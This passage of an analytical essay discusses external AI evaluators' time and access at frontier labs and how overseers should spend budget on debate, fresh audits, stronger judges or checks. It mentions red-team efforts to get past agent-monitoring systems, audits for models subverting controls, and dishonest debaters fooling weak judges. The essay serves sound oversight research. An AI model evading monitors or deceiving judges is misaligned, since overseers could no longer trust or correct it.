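Someone else usually sets the budget for outside evaluators. Under the US executive order of June 2, 2026, AI companies can give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The framework is voluntary (Greenberg Traurig, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*). The White House finalised the details in August without publishing them (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

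Some evaluators have had less time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had ten business days before release to run its own tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

If a model replies within a minute, an evaluator can fit 4,800 rounds into ten working days, so the number of rounds is hardly a constraint. If the evaluator needs answers from the company's staff and each takes a day, there is time for only ten rounds. Halving a dispute over a million steps ten times would leave 1,024 steps, or about 17 hours of reading at a minute each. A full written record would let the evaluator use cross-examination and finish in a day or two, so evaluators on a short visit should ask for records before asking for meetings.

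METR has also worked inside companies for short periods. It spent four weeks assessing the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to METR's list of its own work, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents, and in October it published a similar three-week test at OpenAI, done with an employee of Redwood Research. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. Three weeks is evidently long enough to find some weaknesses, but the tests give little indication of how many remain.

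The newer arrangements last longer or give deeper access. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work on its premises.

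According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, evaluation and internal use. Working full time, the team has roughly 4,000 hours. At a minute a step, they could read about a quarter of the million steps in the worked example, so even with this budget they need to find the right things to read.

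*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment by Transluce, starting in early December. Transluce gets access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning, a selection of internal evaluations, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. It can ask for more access as it learns more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Those decisions matter if each finding determines what to look at next, as in pointer chasing. A refusal, or an approval that took two weeks to arrive, would end the chain. Transluce plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

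Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

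Extra days of testing just before release can't make up for starting too late. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model's final version could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model used inside a company might also do harm long before outsiders can question it.

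Information that reaches evaluators may not reach the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore learn METR's estimate without most of the reasons for it, like a developer who hears only an agent's probability. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. So each conversation may need another round with OpenAI before its content can be published.

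### Where to spend the next hour

An overseer who has one answer from a model and some budget left can run another round, start a fresh conversation, use a stronger judge or do more checking.

If nobody has criticised the answer yet, the evidence favours one round of criticism, which helped in three of Elasky and colleagues' five pairings. A reply to the critic is a poor default because it has mostly helped when the judge had little room to reason and the solver was under pressure to please it.

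It may be better to spend the extra computing on letting the critic reason privately before it speaks. Arcadia Alignment switched off its debaters' private reasoning to save money. Critics then often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, and the team thinks the judge would distrust them by then. A critic that ruled out its mistaken criticisms in private would also leave the judge less to read. Arcadia didn't test this, however.

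Fresh conversations are the best-supported choice when the overseer suspects hidden behaviour but doesn't know what kind. In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, varied batches of prompts worked much better than plain chat. Separate conversations can also run at the same time, so the overseer waits only once. More conversations do mean more reading, though, which makes this option much less attractive if a person has to go through every transcript.

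Using a stronger judge made the largest difference in the fictional-worlds experiment. Without any checks, replacing the 8B judge with the 70B one reduced the dishonest debater's wins from 18.6% to 1.9%, while no number of checks brought the smaller judge's figure below 18.6%. A stronger AI judge can also be cheap. Arcadia spent $3 per question on judging and about $500 on the debaters, so a judge ten times as expensive would have added only about 5% to the bill. Judging would usually be a larger share of the bill, because Arcadia's debaters wrote far more text than a normal debate would need, and a judge that reasoned before answering would cost more than one that produced a single token. Still, an overseer who trusts the stronger model would probably do better to save money elsewhere. Paying for a stronger judge won't solve her problem if the best one available is no more trustworthy than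 the debaters.

I would spend the oversight budget on more checking last, unless the check can settle the dispute. Running a program on an input that supposedly crashes it is worth almost any amount the overseer is likely to spend. Asking a fallible model about one or two statements from a long debate may be worse than not checking at all.

None of these studies gave each option the same budget on the same questions, so they can't rank the options exactly. They provide even less evidence about human judges, since getting a stronger one means finding a scarcer specialist rather than paying slightly more for computing. Researchers could test the options directly by planting flaws in a hundred programs and comparing how many are caught when $20 per program is spent on a second round, fresh conversations, a better judge or extra checks. They should also include programs without flaws, because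 objecting to everything would catch every planted flaw.
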